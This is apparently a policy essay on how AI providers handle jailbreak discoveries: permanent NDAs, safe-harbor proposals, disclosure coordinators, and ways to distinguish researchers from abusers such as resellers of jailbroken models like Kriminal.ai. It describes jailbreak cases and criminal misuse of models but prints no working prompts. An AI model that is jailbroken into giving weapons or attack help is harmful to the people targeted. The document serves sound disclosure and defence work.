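Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that permanent NDAs leave people who find jailbreaks with two bad options. They can join a bounty programme and keep their findings secret forever, or publish on X, as many do. Someone who finds a jailbreak involving weapons of mass destruction but can't get into any programme has nowhere safe to report it.

There is some evidence that NDAs put people off. Moussouris, whom Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote, asks why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them". When OpenAI announced its GPT-5.5 biological bounty, users of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, mostly criticised it. One said the work suited their interests but signing an NDA was "a lot to ask". Such comments show that some capable people don't apply, but not that they then publish, and many of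 them probably never look for a biological jailbreak at all.

NDAs don't seem to be the main reason discoverers publish, since people were already publishing jailbreaks when there were hardly any well-paid bounties to turn down. "Do Anything Now" circulated in ChatGPT's first months, and Pliny posted his GPT-4o jailbreak in May 2024, before Anthropic offered its first five-figure reward. An NDA gives discoverers who want an audience one more reason not to apply, but they would probably have published anyway.

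The argument is more convincing for professional researchers, who want to report what they find but also need to publish to make a living. Andy Nguyen waited for Sony to patch the PlayStation because he could publish afterwards. A programme that never lets him publish offers only money in return for his silence. But professionals can also write publicly about a jailbreak without posting the prompt. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticised xAI in an article for ignoring a universal jailbreak, but did not explain how to reproduce it.

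Anthropic now runs two programmes that would help to test whether permanent NDAs drive people to publish. Its biological programme requires a permanent NDA. Its unpaid channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 requires no NDA, and people who use it may tell other affected companies and may publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. If permanent NDAs do drive people to publish, fewer cyber jailbreaks than biological ones should appear on social media before Anthropic has heard about them.

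The two programmes also differ in pay and subject, and many more people know how to test a model's hacking skills than its knowledge of pathogens. A cleaner test would change only the NDA. Anthropic could randomly choose some applicants to the biological programme and offer them an agreement that lets them describe their method in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed. It could then compare how many people in each group signed up, reported a jailbreak and later published one. Even without an experiment, it could report how many accepted applicants leave when they see the NDA.

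### The provider grades the report

Permanent secrecy is harder to accept when the company that demands it also decides what the report is worth. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies like to announce that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to underrate a successful jailbreak.

Anthropic had a strong interest in giving Amazon's finding a low grade. Accepting the government's view would have meant accepting the loss of its most powerful models shortly before it sold shares to the public. Its grade could still be right, and the outside experts who spoke up mostly agreed with Anthropic, but its interest gives other people a good reason not to take its word for it.

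Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish their grading rules in enough detail for a specialist to predict the result. They would also let a reporter appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and it would have to publish how often it did so. Anthropic's draft cyber scale goes some way towards the first proposal but doesn't include an outside appeal.

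CNAS proposes that two US government agencies reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, assess the risk and decide what the public can safely learn. This might have prevented much of the Fable dispute, because the agencies would have tested the technique before anyone set a deadline. It might also attract reports from people who don't trust the companies, but not from people who, like Pliny, mainly fear what a government will do.

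### The case for secrecy

Providers have good reasons to want jailbreaks kept secret, at least at first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking so they can use AI models to design explosive devices and plan attacks. People like this could copy a published prompt even if they could not have found it themselves.

Keeping a jailbreak secret delays skilled attackers less than others. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute developed an automated way to find jailbreaks without access to a model's internal workings. CNAS reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in April after six hours of testing. A well-resourced group that learned to work as quickly wouldn't need to wait for somebody else to publish, so a fast fix would do more to stop it than a long embargo.

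After a fix, a provider can still worry that someone will adapt the published prompt to get around it. The provider may not know for months whether its new classifier covers all the variants, and an NDA without an end date saves it from having to guess. The problem is that a company could always say another variant might exist, just as a software maker could always ask for more time to finish a patch.

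The kind of harm also matters. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think that Anthropic's cyber channel is more open than its biological programme because the Fable affair put the company under pressure, not because cyber jailbreaks are less dangerous. Pressure probably played a part, since Anthropic announced the channel on the day the export controls ended. But the possible remedies also differ. If a jailbroken model reveals a software flaw, the software's maker can repair it, and publication may help to get that done, whereas nobody can patch people against a pathogen in the same way.

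Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept much of this. Their proposed NDA would still forbid participants to release harmful answers or complete prompts. It would let them describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed delay, inform governments, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to share such information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, so the company that receives a report could pass on the warning. Under the current NDAs, though, the person who found the jailbreak may not be able to find out whether it did, and can't safely assume they are allowed to warn the other companies themselves.

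## Can a promise not to punish researchers be made to work?

A provider can decide in advance how to treat someone who reports a jailbreak, even though it can't control what a government does with the report. In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues drafted wording for a promise not to punish researchers, with a legal safe harbor against lawsuits and a technical one against account bans.

### What the 2024 proposal asks of each side

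In the legal part, the provider promises not to sue, or threaten to sue, anyone who follows its rules for research. It gives up claims under section 1201 of the DMCA and declares the research "authorized" under the CFAA. It also waives any terms of service that would forbid the testing, though only for that testing. If somebody else sues a researcher, the provider will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

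In the technical part, the provider promises to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It also promises not to limit research on the grounds that the results could hurt the company. It agrees to run an access programme with independent and timely review, let people appeal against restrictions, and reinstate anyone it penalised for good-faith work.

Researchers may test only the systems the provider has put in scope, but may try to get any output the usage policy forbids, including by jailbreaking. They must report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if releasing them would be illegal. They must not disrupt the service or harm its users. If they come across other people's data, they must stop, report it and delete their copies.

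The proposal's most important condition for the legal promise is that the company can't be the only one to decide who acted in good faith. If the company sued a researcher anyway, the researcher could justify their conduct in court. Going to court is too slow a way to restore a suspended account, so Longpre and colleagues sketch a separate procedure. Researchers register before they start, giving their names, institution, API key, timeline and the forbidden topics they plan to test. When monitoring flags an account, the company checks for a registration and can suspend the account if it finds none.

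If there is a registration, the provider checks whether the institution is recognised, whether the violations match the registered topics and dates, and whether the researcher has published anything without the required notice. It can still suspend someone who passes these checks, but it must give the institution its reasons. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a time limit of perhaps 30 days.

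In practice, the technical safe harbor is more a promise of quick, fair review than of uninterrupted access. A provider can realistically keep that promise, but it does little for hobbyists. Someone who posts jailbreaks under a pseudonym on launch day, as Pliny did, would probably fail the checks on institutional affiliation and notice to the provider.

The proposal also has universities, public bodies or nonprofits approve researchers in the provider's place. Each would give its researchers access through its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse. The University of Michigan played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. A nonprofit could in principle vouch for a talented hobbyist, but it would have good reason to refuse if it had to take responsibility for a stranger's misuse. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could choose only a few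 partners and leave out its critics.

### Why a promise not to sue leaves the account exposed

A provider can keep a promise not to sue a researcher and still suspend the researcher's account, because a suspension isn't legal action. A researcher who only types prompts is also more likely to be suspended than sued.

Waiving the terms of service for some research helps a little, because the provider can't then fairly call that research a violation. This removes the usual reason for a ban, but the provider can still impose one.

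A company that never meant to sue researchers gives up almost nothing by promising not to. Protecting researchers' accounts takes more work, because the company has to change its monitoring, keep a register and pay people to review cases quickly. This probably explains why companies have been more willing to promise not to sue.

### HackerOne's version

HackerOne (2026) launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January, a standard text its customers can adopt. The table compares HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* with the 2024 proposal and the bounty policy Anthropic published on HackerOne in May 2026.

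| | 2024 proposal | HackerOne's AI statement | Anthropic's bounty policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | No lawsuits or threats | No lawsuits, and no reporting the researcher | No legal action |
| Terms of service | Waived for the research | Limited exemption | No waiver |
| Accounts | No penalties; reinstatement after mistakes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| If someone else sues | Company makes the good faith known | The same, on request | Not mentioned |
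| Who judges good faith | Not the company alone | Not specified | Anthropic alone |
| Jailbreaks | Covered | Covered if the programme accepts them | Out of scope |

HackerOne's text covers safety bypasses and testing for an "unintended outcome", so it should protect someone who got a model to explain how to make a weapon, kept the answer private and reported it. But HackerOne's guidance for customers, *Safe Harbor*, states that adopting the safe harbor doesn't change a programme's scope. A company could display the badge while its bounty rules exclude jailbreaks, and a researcher would then have to ask whether the promise applied to them.

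The statement also covers only research reported to the company while the programme is active. A person who tries 500 jailbreak prompts without success has violated the usage policy 500 times and may have nothing to report. The wording doesn't make clear whether those attempts are protected.

It is hard to tell who has adopted the text. HackerOne named no adopters at the launch, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's requests for comment, according to *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Customers have to opt in, whereas new programmes get HackerOne's older safe harbor for ordinary security research by default. Even so, only 29% of programmes had the older one in May 2026, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). Anthropic had the older safe harbor on a previous programme, which has since closed. In HackerOne's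 record of Anthropic's May 2026 policy, the fields for both safe harbors are blank, which suggests that the company had adopted neither but doesn't prove it.

### What the large providers promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asks people to email the company about jailbreaks but excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" from the research it covers. Someone who reports a jailbreak is therefore not clearly protected for the testing that found it. Anthropic's newer bounty policy has the same gap. The best-protected people are those the company accepts into its biological jailbreak programme, who test on accounts opened for the purpose.

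Some of Anthropic's other terms are generous. It promises never to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws to other companies. If it changes its bounty policy, the old version still applies to earlier reports.

In 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI went further and extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although they found the scope somewhat ambiguous. A version of its bounty rules from that year promised protection for "model issues research" that followed the policy. Its current disclosure page contains no safe harbor and refers readers to the bounty rules.

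OpenAI's later programmes mostly exclude jailbreaks. OpenAI leaves them out of its policy on cataloguing security flaws and asks people to report them through "dedicated channels". The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) announced also excludes them, but it covers ways of evading account bans, so OpenAI may pay someone for showing how banned users get back in.

The evidence on Google and Meta is older. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that Google had no safe harbor for research on its models, and that Meta's covered only privacy and security flaws in Llama 2, such as leaks of training data. xAI (now SpaceXAI) excludes problems with its models from its bounty.

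The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI offers some outside testers stronger protection. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, is voluntary and applies to providers of the most advanced models, of which its drafters expected about 5 to 15. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the final version made independent external evaluation mandatory after earlier talk of dropping it. Companies that sign also agree not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators meet conditions on safety, user data and disclosure.

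The word "technically" extends the protection to accounts. But each company chooses its evaluators using criteria it publishes, so the code doesn't protect a hobbyist who never applied. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### Would abusers claim to be researchers?

Someone caught misusing a model could claim they were testing it. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on what people did, whatever they call themselves. An abuser who sells a jailbreak, or never reports it, has broken the research rules, and the provider can still ban or sue them.

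This reply is convincing for lawsuits. A provider can study the evidence for months before it sues, so a promise to spare honest researchers doesn't help an abuser much. Deciding whether to ban an account is harder, because the person may still be getting dangerous answers while the provider decides. Registration prevents people from inventing a research project after they are caught, but a patient abuser could register one in advance.

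The provider can limit that risk by suspending accounts first and reviewing them afterwards, as the proposal allows. For subjects such as biological weapons, where one successful jailbreak could be disastrous, it can require people to test on special accounts. Refusing all protection also does harm, because it deters researchers more than abusers.

### Prosecutors and other companies

A provider can't promise that the government won't prosecute. Longpre and colleagues accept this and suggest that protection from criminal charges may need legislation. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that without further guidance from the Justice Department on AI research, industry had to do the groundwork itself.

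The provider's promise can still affect a criminal case. Much of US hacking law depends on whether someone had authorisation, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that a researcher lacked it if the computer's owner had granted it in writing. The promise doesn't protect researchers from charges where permission is irrelevant, such as possessing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, even if they keep it as evidence for a report.

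A company's promise doesn't bind other companies either. HackerOne's statement applies only to systems that the adopting company owns or controls. Many people use Claude inside Cursor, a coding tool made by another firm, and a promise from Anthropic wouldn't stop Cursor's maker from closing their accounts or suing them. GitHub's bounty terms partly address this problem. GitHub gives a researcher's name to a third party only with the researcher's written permission, and it seeks a commitment from the third party not to sue.

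### Can a provider withdraw protection from its critics?

A company that judges good faith by itself can find bad faith in someone whose results embarrass it. Midjourney, for example, had a large financial interest in the question Reid Southen was investigating when it banned him. Longpre and colleagues want protection to hold "even when it exposes a company to criticism", so their draft forbids a provider from limiting research that goes against its interests.

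HackerOne's guidance is similar. A company and a researcher should try to agree on whether the work was done in good faith, and look to common standards if they can't. The company may not remove protection retroactively over a later disagreement. But these rules aren't in the AI statement that companies adopt, so a researcher may find it hard to hold a company to them. Anthropic will "generally presume" good faith in people who follow its guidelines, but keeps the final decision.

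Providers have a legitimate reason to want the final decision on suspensions. If an outsider made a company restore an account and the user then used the model to hurt someone, the public would blame the company. One compromise would let the provider suspend anyone immediately and have an independent reviewer decide, within the proposed 30 days, whether the suspension should stand. If the reviewer lifted it, the researcher would get back an account they needed for other work, but the provider could still refuse them access to its most dangerous capabilities.

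### Reporting through a third party

A discoverer who doesn't trust a provider can send the report to an intermediary. The intermediary can withhold the discoverer's name, keep a dated copy of the report, and warn other companies whose models have the same weakness. A dated copy might have settled whether Microsoft had received reports from Nightmare Eclipse.

Withholding the name protects people less than it seems to, because a useful report usually contains the prompt. The provider can search its records for that prompt and find the account that sent it. But an outsider also knows that the person reported the jailbreak before publishing anything, and can object if the provider treats them as an abuser.

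Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center, a clearinghouse that would send standardised reports to every company affected. A group that included several of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI, an open-source website that does part of this job. They began by auditing 12 existing reporting systems, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, *FLARE-AI*, 2026).

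Of the 12 reporting systems, only 3 let people report anonymously, 9 allowed public disclosure, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. OpenAI's form on the bounty site Bugcrowd had 7 fields, while one run by MITRE, a US research nonprofit, had 53. Many AI researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic already had reporting channels. People who receive reports said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only the CERT Coordination Center and Google asked about this.

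People reporting a flaw through FLARE-AI first say whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs them to the proper authorities and doesn't accept the material. Everyone else must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The site then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it without giving a name and choose who receives it, and FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy.

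Jailbreak reports could go to VINCE, the platform that the CERT Coordination Center uses to handle software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* says that the centre's experts and a separate AI security team will review the reports and, if a report warrants it, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also give the flaw a public identification number and publish a note about it. The centre has some experience with such reports, since it published the 2025 note on the "Inception" jailbreak.

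Most of the network isn't running yet. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) described the site at its release on 1 July as a demo that delivered reports to only a few organisations. For the rest, the site produces a file and a list of suggested recipients, and the reporter has to send it. That may still save time, since Zhu and colleagues estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could otherwise take a day or more filling in forms. Security researchers tried early versions using real flaws they had found, but the team hasn't yet measured whether the site leads more people to report.

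Sending a report to more organisations also makes it more likely to leak. If each of 12 recipients had a 1% chance of leaking an unfixed jailbreak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 11%. Some of the databases FLARE-AI can suggest exist to make incidents public, so a discoverer with a universal jailbreak should send it only to the affected providers and a coordinator such as CERT until the providers have fixed it. FLARE-AI also doesn't provide a safe harbor, which researchers still need, according to Longpre and colleagues' paper on the site.

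### Evaluators who set their own terms

Organisations that test AI models professionally can also set rules for how they treat providers. In August 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a *Responsible Disclosure Policy* that separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. Security vulnerabilities include ordinary software flaws and a "small minority" of safeguard weaknesses, such as universal jailbreaks and those that give serious help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Transluce generally reports these to the developer first and, if the system is publicly available, publishes within 60 days unless both sides agree to wait longer. It may also warn other developers whose models could have the same weakness.

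For behavioural flaws such as flattery, manipulation, hate speech and bad responses to people in distress, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether the developer could fix the flaw in time and whether secrecy would protect anyone. For example, reporting that a chatbot handles suicidal users badly helps people choose a safer product and is of very little use to attackers.

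This division makes more sense than one rule for every failure, but a strict reading of its definition of a security vulnerability would exclude some of the most dangerous jailbreaks. Transluce requires that "a specific technical fix exists and is feasible", and a universal jailbreak may have no such fix, especially in an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Transluce still wouldn't have to publish the details of such jailbreaks, because a separate exception lets it withhold any that would do more harm than good.

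Transluce may also refuse to give advance notice to a developer that has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbor, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. This gives providers that want early warning a practical reason to protect testers. One small nonprofit has limited leverage, but other evaluators could adopt the same condition. A standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, already requires evaluators to publish a disclosure policy. Each evaluator can still give up some of its freedom by signing an NDA, and Transluce accepts that it may have to sign one to get privileged access to a model.

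## How can a provider tell researchers and hobbyists from abusers?

A safe harbor protects only people who act in good faith, so a provider that offers one still has to work out which of the people it traced did. It can look at what they asked the model for, what they did with the answers, whether they reported the jailbreak, and who they are. The most reliable evidence of abuse is that someone sold a jailbreak or used it to hurt people, but the provider often can't find that in its own records.

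### Requests, volume and output

A researcher who tests a model's safeguards has to ask for the same things an abuser wants, so a provider can learn little about motive from the text of a request. Ordinary requests can also be part of an attack. OpenAI places a "meaningful share" of the threat activity it sees in a "gray zone", where translating a text or building a website could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. In one case involving Korean-language malware, the requests included help with browser extensions, a sample privacy policy and cryptocurrency software, and many of them could have come from any developer. OpenAI disabled all the accounts because of what the operation was doing as a whole.

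Providers also ban legitimate users by mistake. In the forum post *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user who recruits security staff blames their account's deactivation on pasting applicants' résumés into ChatGPT. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, but software could easily flag a résumé full of hacking skills as abuse.

The number of suspicious requests an account sends can be just as misleading. A researcher who tries 10 wordings on each of 500 forbidden questions sends 5,000 such requests, while an abuser who has bought a working jailbreak may need to send only one.

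A provider can learn more from what someone does after a safeguard fails. A person who only wants to show that a jailbreak works can stop at the first forbidden answer, while someone who plans to use the answer has reason to ask follow-up questions. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) argue that a provider should track what an account has obtained over time, because users can easily fake their stated purpose. The method assumes that each person uses only one account. Tracking would also flag some of the most useful researchers. A successful participant in Anthropic's biological bounty collects the same information an abuser would, and Anthropic can tell the two apart only because participants use special accounts.

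The provider usually can't see what happens to the output once the user copies it. If someone sends a phishing email written with its model, the provider may not find out until a victim complains, if at all.

### Reports, names and employers

A prompt private report is strong evidence of good faith, because it helps the provider fix the jailbreak. It counts for more if the person sent it before the provider contacted them, since anyone can promise to cooperate after being caught. A missing or late report is much weaker evidence of bad faith. Many AI researchers don't know that reporting channels exist, and even Andy Nguyen took nine months to tell Sony about his PlayStation 4 flaw.

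People who publish under their own names have a reputation to protect and are easier to sue, so they have more reason to behave well. But plenty of hobbyists stay anonymous because they fear a ban or don't want their employer to find out. Criminals care about reputation too, but they build it under pseudonyms, among other criminals.

An employer or university can confirm who someone is and discipline them for misconduct, but it can't guarantee their motives. Abdelhamid Naceri, the former Microsoft employee behind the Windows exploits, would probably have passed any test based on credentials.

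Registering research in advance helps a provider mainly when someone departs from the plan they registered. If they register a study of hate speech and then ask for help with nerve agents, the provider has good reason to step in. Registration is little help in identifying an abuser who registers a plausible project and keeps to it, or a hobbyist who finds a jailbreak by accident while playing with a chatbot and had no project to register.

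### Two people-for-hire models: Kriminal.ai and Trim

Two commercial operations reported in 2026 behaved quite differently from a typical hobbyist. One of them, Kriminal.ai, is a website that sells what it calls an unrestricted AI. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that subscriptions range from $12.99 to $99 a month and that customers pay in cryptocurrency without an identity check. The most expensive plan includes AI personas for tasks such as writing attack code and building false identities.

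Kriminal, a criminal AI tool, told users of a cybercrime network that it wasn't a jailbreak of another company's model. ThreatDown found the names of Kriminal's suppliers in code the site sends to visitors' browsers. The site relies mostly on Grok and offers Claude for long documents, although the code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to Claude. SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) also covered the findings. Kriminal's approach seems to be common. Trend Micro's *An Update on the State of Criminal AI* describes a criminal market consolidating around services that resell jailbroken commercial models, despite repeated claims of independent models.

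The model provider can see more of Kriminal's operation than other suppliers can, because it receives the prompts. Kriminal adds the same block of instructions to every request, so a provider that recognised the block could find the account without knowing anything about the website. ThreatDown's argument that no single supplier can see the whole operation applies better to the payment company, which sees a payment, and the hosting company, which sees traffic.

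The second case is a Russian-speaking hacker known as Trim. According to *Cato CTRL Insights* (Maor, 2026), he joined a cybercrime forum on 13 March and posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) gives the date as 31 March. Trim said he was new and wanted to earn the forum's trust. On 21 June, he returned with a tool that used Claude to look for weaknesses in websites. He offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners to help him make money from the tool.

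| | Hobbyist | Trim in March | Trim in June | Kriminal.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Gives the jailbreak away | Sold nothing, but said his income depended on his methods | Sought business partners | Charged customers |
| Audience | Friends or social media | A cybercrime forum | The same forum | The public, with advertising to criminals |
| Access to the model | Own account | Told readers where to buy black-market API keys | Used a $4 black-market key | Resold other companies' models |
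| Advertised purpose | Curiosity or fun | Writing malware | Scanning websites for flaws | Attack code, identity fraud and more |

Selling is the clearest difference, but Trim started selling late. In March, he was giving away a tutorial to gain a reputation, as hobbyists often do. His choice of forum and his advice on buying black-market keys were already bad signs, but Anthropic could have seen them only by reading the forum. Its own records would have shown prompts sent with a key that he could replace for another $4. Even a provider that watches its own traffic closely therefore benefits from reports by security companies that watch criminal markets.

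The evidence against Kriminal is that it sold a way around other companies' safeguards and advertised it for crime. Reselling a model isn't suspicious in itself, since thousands of ordinary apps do it, and neither is charging for security tests.

### An offer that abusers should refuse

A provider can avoid judging each person by making an offer that honest discoverers are likely to accept and abusers are likely to refuse. Economists call this screening. A bounty that requires a legal name, full technical details and an embargo should appeal to people who want credit or money for a discovery. It should put off anyone who wants to keep using the jailbreak, because full details help the provider block it.

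Suppose that accepting these terms costs an honest discoverer H and an abuser A, and that the bounty pays R. The offer separates the two when

H < R < A

A hypothetical hobbyist might need $1,000 to make up for the paperwork and the wait. A seller who earns $4,000 a month from the same jailbreak, and expects it to work for another six months, would lose $24,000 if the provider patched it immediately. A $10,000 bounty would therefore attract the hobbyist but not the seller. Having to give a legal name deters the seller further, since it makes a lawsuit or prosecution easier.

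The seller can still get around this. If the provider takes four months to patch the jailbreak, the seller can collect the $10,000 and keep selling until the patch. He loses only the last two months of sales, worth $8,000. An embargo on publishing the jailbreak doesn't help, because the provider can't see private sales. He could also wait to claim the bounty until the jailbreak has only two weeks left, when reporting it would cost him $2,000 in sales.

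Some sellers probably earn so little that a large bounty would tempt them from the start. Kriminal claims on its homepage that its 2,300 active users have sent 18,400 messages, or eight each. At ten cents a message, those messages would have brought in $1,840. The figures may be invented, and its income could be higher because subscribers also pay for messages they never send.

Paying a seller still lets the provider get the jailbreak and close it, but the payment doesn't prove the seller's good faith. A provider could pay part of the bounty at once and the rest after the patch, if it has found no evidence of a sale in the meantime. Finding the technique in another account wouldn't prove a sale, because two people can discover the same jailbreak independently.

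The offer can also repel honest people. A critic who makes a living by publishing might put the cost of a permanent NDA at $50,000, and would refuse the $10,000 for reasons unrelated to abuse. A permanent NDA is a poor screening device because it greatly harms critics but barely affects sellers, who don't want to publish anyway. Disclosing full details and having the flaw patched quickly hurt sellers much more than critics, so a provider that wants to separate the two should insist on the details and let the embargo end.

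Bounties often screen for skill as well. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* encouraged experienced red teamers (people who test systems by attacking them) and others with "demonstrated expertise" in finding jailbreaks to apply. This saves Anthropic from reading many weak submissions, but skill is weak evidence of motive, since Trim was skilled too.

### Vetted access for security and biology

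Some professionals have no interest in jailbreaks for their own sake but run into safeguards while doing legitimate work. OpenAI and Anthropic check who these people are and then offer them versions of their models that block less, so they have less reason to jailbreak the ordinary versions.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers for security work. OpenAI's Daybreak, the current form of the Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, has two. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out separate terms for the life sciences.

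| Programme | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Government photo ID for individuals, business verification for organisations, and a description of their security work |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Evidence such as accreditation, certifications or published work |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems | In-depth review with the US government |
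| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Identity checks; individuals also need a paid plan and a hardware security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | OpenAI's review of the organisation and its planned use |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | Verifiable affiliation and a purpose that fits the institution's mission |

Anthropic also has a programme for life scientists, developed with the US government. According to its *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants by September 2026 and planned to admit more. An earlier scheme, described in OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, accepted only select institutions that already had service agreements with OpenAI.

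Anthropic can remove a member who serves customers through the programme without separate approval, and OpenAI forbids members to share or sell their access. These rules are sensible because resale most clearly distinguishes Kriminal from a researcher. Anthropic also requires members' data to be available for monitoring, with exceptions for some organisations, and normally has people review automated safety flags.

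Approval doesn't prove that a member is harmless. OpenAI's *Enterprise trusted access for cyber* acknowledges that its checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and OpenAI relies on its other safeguards to catch some of it. Approval also doesn't give members permission to jailbreak anything. Anthropic applies its usage policy in full to every tier, and it keeps its biology safeguards in place for people it has approved for security work.

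A rejection is even weaker evidence of bad intent, because Anthropic could turn down a respectable company for any of the reasons it lists. These include work outside the programme's defensive purpose, difficulty confirming who the organisation is, and the risk that somebody could compel the organisation to hand over its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police.

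OpenAI has also removed access from some individual members by mistake, because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access. Its support staff aren't allowed to override a failed verification or give details of the checks behind it. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, support told one applicant that the scheme didn't allow retries or appeals, but OpenAI now says the process sometimes offers another attempt. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which is fairer to people who failed because of a missing document.

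### Who fails a credentials test

Anonymous or self-taught people are at a disadvantage in all of these programmes. Individuals can reach only the lowest security tier at either company, however skilled they are. OpenAI's lowest tier doesn't reduce refusals on its newest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, while Anthropic's includes its Mythos models. OpenAI's biology programme doesn't admit individuals.

Anonymous discoverers can't apply for trusted access without revealing who they are. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must pass a government ID check and bank-style customer checks. Someone who has published good jailbreaks under a pseudonym for years would have to link that work to their legal name. OpenAI also excludes anyone under 18 and people in some regions. A gifted 17-year-old therefore can't get approved access,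 though their age is no evidence of abuse.

These requirements make more sense for deciding who gets a more dangerous model than for deciding whom to punish. A provider should know who someone is before giving them help with attack code that it refuses to everyone else. But someone using an ordinary account hasn't asked for special trust, and their lack of a certificate or an employer isn't evidence against them.

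Credentials can also make abuse easier to hide. A verified account is worth more to a thief because unusual requests from it attract less suspicion. OpenAI's hardware keys make such accounts harder to steal, but they don't stop members from misusing their own accounts.

A provider could judge people without credentials by their record. A pseudonymous discoverer who has sent five accurate reports and kept every embargo has shown more good faith than a newcomer with a university email address. The provider could keep that record without knowing the discoverer's legal name, although it might need the name to pay them.

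### How many innocent people does a good test catch?

Even an accurate test can flag as many innocent people as abusers. Suppose a provider traces 1,000 accounts that used jailbreaks, and 50 of them belong to abusers. Its test catches 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It flags 45 abusers, but also about 48 of the other 950, because there are so many more of them.

The provider could ask a second reviewer to check the flagged accounts, and act only if the reviewer agrees. If the second review is equally accurate and entirely independent, the result is much better for innocent people:

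| | Abusers caught | Abusers missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 45 | 5 | About 48 |
| Two independent reviews that both have to agree | About 40 | About 10 | About 2 |

The second review spares about 46 innocent people but lets about five more abusers go. That is probably worthwhile if the abusers are making crude images, but not if they are building weapons.

The results also depend on how common abusers are. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts belonged to abusers, one review would flag nine of them and about 50 others, so only about 15% of the flagged accounts would belong to abusers. Providers don't know the true proportion, but they could estimate it by investigating a random sample of traced accounts much more thoroughly than usual.

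Two real reviews would probably not be independent. Both reviewers usually work from the same transcript, so a request that looks sinister to the first will probably look sinister to the second. They may also follow the same guidelines, and the second may know that somebody has already flagged the account. If the second reviewer agreed with half of the first one's mistakes, about 24 innocent people would remain flagged instead of two. Nobody appears to have published data on how often two such reviews make the same mistake.

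A provider can make a second review more independent by hiding the first verdict and giving the reviewer new evidence, including the user's explanation and any reports the user had sent earlier. An abuser could make up a convincing story, but the reviewer could check parts of it, such as whether a client had ordered a security test.

### Matching the response to the conduct

Since a provider will often be unsure of someone's motive, it makes sense to base the response mainly on what they did and how much harm could follow. A reasonable scale might look like this:

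| What the person did | Response |
|---|---|
| Reported the jailbreak privately | No penalty, and a reward if the rules allow one |
| Got harmless or freely available output and did nothing else with it | A note explaining how to report jailbreaks |
| Repeatedly sought dangerous output for no clear reason | Temporary limits on the account, a request for an explanation, and a quick review |
| Published a working universal jailbreak without reporting it | A warning or short suspension, which the provider lifts if they help with the fix |
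| Got detailed help with a weapon that could kill many people | Immediate suspension, followed by a review |
| Sold access or used the output to harm someone | Closure of every linked account, warnings to other providers, and possibly legal action |

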